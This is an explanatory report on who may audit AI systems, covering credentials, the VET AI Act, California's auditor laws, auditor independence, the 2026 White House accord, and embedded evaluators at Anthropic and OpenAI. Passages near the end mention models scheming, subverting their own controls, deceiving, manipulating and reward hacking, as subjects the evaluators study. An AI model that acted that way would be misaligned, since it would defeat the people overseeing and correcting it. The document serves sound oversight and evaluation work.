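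The pressure group Fathom favours testing. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in its newsletter, fathomai, compares independent verification to a crash test and contrasts it with an audit of "a company's paperwork". This contrast undervalues the paperwork, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone is not enough for a buyer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, introduced a credential for individuals called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor. The exam covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques. The credential adds AI knowledge to existing assurance experience, which is a quick way to increase the supply of AI auditors. It is less useful to machine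 learning researchers, who would have to qualify as auditors first.

The AICPA has joined with AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, to combine auditing and AI expertise in one service. Their 2026 service pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a service provider's controls over matters such as data security, with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It includes quarterly technical testing of the agents, according to *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune (Desai, 2026). Quarterly tests could catch changes that an annual audit would miss. But the AIUC-1 certificate applies to an agent and does not establish that a particular accountant is competent to test one.

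Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, whereas assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Avani Desai wrote that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in stricter rules for assessors, but this point about expertise is sound. Desai also criticised the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026, because it calls for outside assessments without defining who may do them.

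Other groups are also trying to organise the profession. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI does audits, named the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors as one. Companies choosing an auditor now have no federal criteria for comparing the growing number of credentials.

### The VET AI Act

Congress has considered a bill that would supply such criteria. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, announced the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act on 1 July 2024, about three months after NTIA's report (Axios, *Hickenlooper to roll out AI auditing bill*, 2024). As announced, the bill would have NIST develop recommendations for certifying outside evaluators (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*). Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia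 Republican, reintroduced the bill in 2025, after the Senate Commerce Committee had approved an earlier version, according to MeriTalk.

The 2025 text of the U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* deals with audits and auditors separately. NIST would have a year to write voluntary guidelines for internal and external assurance. Within 90 days of their publication, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an advisory committee of up to 20 people to consider who should carry out the assurance. The committee would need at least one representative from each of 12 kinds of organisation, including AI developers, AI assessors, civil rights groups, labour organisations and accreditation bodies.

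The committee would study how other fields license, certify or accredit those who check compliance. Within another year, it would recommend what qualifications, expertise and professional licences AI assessors should have, and advise whether a combination of existing programmes could provide them. Combining programmes would be cheaper than creating a new profession, and ISACA's credential is an example of how it might work.

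The bill already contains a minimum definition of a qualified outside evaluator. The evaluator must be independent of the company, have demonstrated expertise in relevant technical fields, including data privacy and security and AI risk management, and be familiar with the type of system under review. The definition does not mention statistics or discrimination law, so an evaluator could arguably meet it and still be a poor choice for the hiring tool.

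Under the bill, the Commerce Department would also study whether assurance providers have enough staff, tools and computing power, and how much demand their services have. It would consider using laboratories that NIST already accredits under its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. This order is sensible because the government would learn how many auditors exist before anyone made the credentials compulsory.

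The process would also be slow, because the deadlines for the guidelines, the committee's appointment and its report add up to about 27 months. If the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the recommendations could arrive as late as the end of March 2029, and the Commerce Secretary would only have to consider them.

That has little chance of happening under the present bill. LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) lists the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 31 July 2025 as the latest action. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

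### State rules on who may audit

California has gone further than Congress. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that give the state's Government Operations Agency a role in overseeing AI auditors. Under SB 813, the agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, identify suitable metrics and employ people with enough technical expertise. The agency must also set procedures for suspending organisations that depart from proper standards or misrepresent their qualifications.

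Designation resembles accreditation, since it applies to an organisation and depends on evidence of competence. The law lets the agency decide how much expertise is "sufficient" and does not require developers to hire a designated organisation. SB 813 also follows Goodman's preference for openness, because each organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its standards and methods.

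The other law, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory for auditors. The agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules. This gives California a limited version of the PCAOB's registration and disciplinary powers.

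Registration is a weaker sign of competence than designation, though clients may well mistake a registration number for proof of skill. Auditors must pay an annual fee and provide specified information, but the official summary of AB 1405 mentions no exam or minimum training. Citizen Portal reported that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft as "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, warned that a registry without such standards would "breed distrust". SB 813 only partly meets this objection. Its criteria should be ready a year before the registry opens, but they apply to organisations seeking designation, and an auditor can register without being designated.

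AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The exemption spares them duplicate regulation and may bring established firms into the market sooner. But an accounting licence is no evidence that its holder can test a model, so clients will still need to ask about technical experience.

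Virginia is considering a full licence for independent AI auditors. HB 797, enacted in 2026, requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study licensing and recommend legislation to establish it through a new or existing agency. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects legislators to take up a bill in early 2027.

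## Auditor independence and the 2026 White House accord

A company that wants an AI audit usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see. This lets the company influence the result without asking anyone to lie. Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool invites bids from three firms. Two offer to check only the advertised claim that the tool agrees with recruiters 90% of the time, while the third would also compare selection rates by group. The vendor hires one of the first two, which honestly reports that the claim is true. If the vendor had hired the third firm, the vendor could still have withheld the records of rejected applicants or hired a different auditor the next year.

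An auditor is independent if it has no financial, commercial or other ties that could bias its findings. Goodman pointed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's rules for American financial auditors and the rules for auditors of large online platforms in Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act as models.

### Independence rules for financial and platform auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron's collapse. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen more than its audit fee. The Act bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a public company it audits, including bookkeeping, legal services and the design of financial information systems. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. A firm also cannot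 audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

The Act also takes the choice of auditor away from the managers whose accounts the auditor checks. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work.

Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. A firm cannot do the audit if, in the preceding 12 months, it sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters being audited, and it must agree not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.

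Under a similar rule for hiring software, a consultancy that finished building a vendor's bias-monitoring system on 31 March 2026 could not begin auditing it in January 2027, but could in April 2027. In both months, the consultancy would have much the same interest in finding that its system works. A fixed period is easy to check but is only a rough guess at how long a conflict of interest lasts.

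Both laws leave the audited company paying for the audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley ban would have reduced the $27 million Enron paid Andersen for other work, but Andersen would still have earned $25 million a year from the audit.

### Capture and audit-washing

Goodman noted the objection that formally independent auditors can still become captive to those who pay them. An auditor with no shares in the vendor and no consulting contract still wants the vendor's business next year. Other vendors may learn which auditors are strict and avoid them.

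One proposed solution is to fund auditors from another source, such as a levy on developers, the government or donors. A levy would do little by itself if each developer could still choose which auditor received its share, because the developer could keep rewarding a lenient one. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the auditor.

If companies keep both powers, one likely result is audit-washing, or false reassurance from a weak audit. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, described how this could happen without fraud. An evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A buyer who would otherwise have tested the product may rely on the report instead and end up worse off than with no audit.

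### What the accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier (the most advanced) models, so it does not cover the hiring vendor unless the vendor builds such a model.

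Each company committed to four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
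- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and the outside auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

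The outside assessment is narrower than the audits NTIA wanted because it tests whether controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the company intends its filter to block only the most obvious requests for help with a cyberattack, an auditor could give the filter a good report for doing so reliably, even though slightly reworded requests get through. This is close to claim validation, which is insufficient by itself under Goodman's recommendation. An auditor under the accord may apply stricter criteria, but the company doesn't have to hire one who does.

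The board committee resembles the audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley but has less power. The accord has it oversee the external auditor but doesn't give it the right to appoint the auditor or set the fee, so managers could choose the auditor who assesses their own controls. Reports go to the committee, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish them.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reported that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and they agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Those meetings could produce rules for auditors, but the companies writing the rules would also be the auditors' clients.

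### The December deadlines

The September text had no dates, but on 3 December 2026 the White House announced several after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also announce a process for putting internal controls in place by that date.

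Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an assessment, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could help by pointing out weaknesses while the company is still drafting the standards. But an auditor that helps write them will later judge a system it helped design, which is the kind of conflict that Sarbanes-Oxley and Article 37 try to prevent. The audit also has no completion date, so a company could meet every deadline by the end of January without anyone outside the company having assessed any of its controls.

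### The missing rules for auditors

Desai called the accord encouraging but complained that it does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with the accord even if their assessments differed greatly in rigour. Desai wanted minimum qualifications, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai also wanted assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before starting.

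Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another firm that sells such audits, also asked for rules for auditors in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Sullivan argued that a credible audit market protects the public and keeps careless competitors from undercutting auditors who do the work properly. Both firms would gain from rules that favour established auditors. But undercutting is a real problem, because buyers who cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one have little reason to pay more for the thorough one.

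The dates announced in December do not address this criticism. The administration generally holds, as Trump put it in September, that companies should police themselves, which leaves them to choose the rules for auditors. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable to that approach. He described the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", though one that left questions unanswered.

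Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers and practitioners had proposed more detailed terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter concerns evaluators who work inside a company with access to its staff and systems. Under the proposal, AI companies could not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or have other significant business with them, and payment could not depend on the findings. Evaluators would have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, with exceptions for customers' data, and could speak directly to the board.

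The letter would also let companies withhold material from a published report only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety. Some signatories work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce and METR, and so have an interest in better access, but many of the letter's conditions restrict evaluators too.

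### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. METR can examine this material and publish its evidence and conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication. The company can, however, require narrow redactions.

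Anthropic also defined independence, which the accord had not done. Under its definition, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's limit on other commercial business would need to be applied with particular care to a large consultancy, which may have many reasons to want a good relationship with an AI developer.

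An assessment that METR published on 5 November gives some idea of how redaction works in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free tokens to use Anthropic's models. It used most of them for data analysis.

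METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence.

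METR's willingness to disclose the redactions is some evidence of its independence. However, the assessment would not satisfy the accord by itself, because it measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models and the accord requires an assessment of whether safety controls work.

Before the October announcement, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges added that METR had too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

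The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. The social ties also matter, and a rule about fees or consulting contracts would not cover them. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but the company can still threaten to withdraw the access METR needs to do its work.

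### OpenAI and its four assessors

In November, OpenAI instead divided the work among Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has access within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company's protocols also deal with disputes, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, none of which the accord covers.

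Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment and controls, or those of their successors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This helps guard against audit-washing, because readers can learn what Apollo could not examine even when they cannot see the confidential evidence.

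Apollo and OpenAI had already worked together to stress-test training methods meant to prevent models from scheming. That experience should help Apollo find faults. Under a rule like Article 37, someone would have to decide whether the earlier work was independent testing or a service related to the matters now under review. The answer would depend on how much Apollo had helped shape the methods.

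Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project. Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Because Transluce will check OpenAI's own methods for detecting problems, the project comes close to the outside assessment in the accord.

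| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Staff and length | Six METR staff | Apollo: six people for four months; Transluce: six weeks |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

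OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot did not fulfil Altman's pledge of 12 September. He found it plausible that the pilot met OpenAI's commitments under the accord, as the company claimed (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). The pilot could meet those commitments and still fall short of Altman's pledge, because the accord does not specify how much access an evaluator needs.

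The two companies' arrangements still compare well with many earlier ones. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* found that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lacked features that are standard in more established industries, such as access to non-public information. METR's team at Anthropic now has a good deal of that access. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms, and another signatory could choose weaker arrangements without breaking the accord.

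### Separating payment from the choice of auditor

In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they will keep their funding after an unflattering report, but it does not specify one. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, has proposed a clearinghouse. If the clearinghouse only listed evaluators or collected their reports, each developer could still choose and pay a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would have to handle the money and assign the evaluators.

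Suppose 20 vendors of hiring software each pay $100,000 a year into a common fund, and a clearinghouse uses the $2 million to assign and pay auditors. An auditor who criticises one vendor would not lose that vendor's business, because the vendor would have no say in the next assignment. The vendors might still press the clearinghouse to drop strict auditors, especially if they were free to withdraw their money. A compulsory levy would reduce that risk but would probably need legislation.

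The Center for Democracy & Technology's warning that reliable evaluations are hard to build also applies to audits paid for from a common fund. Common funding removes a reason to choose an easy test, but an honest auditor still may not know which test is right. While the methods remain unsettled, a developer can dismiss an unwelcome result as bad science, and outsiders will struggle to judge the dispute. Independent review of the auditor's work, which Desai recommended, would help more with this than changing who pays.

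An auditor funded through a clearinghouse would still usually need the developer's permission to see confidential material, because no US federal law gives AI auditors a general right of access. Article 37, by contrast, obliges platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises.
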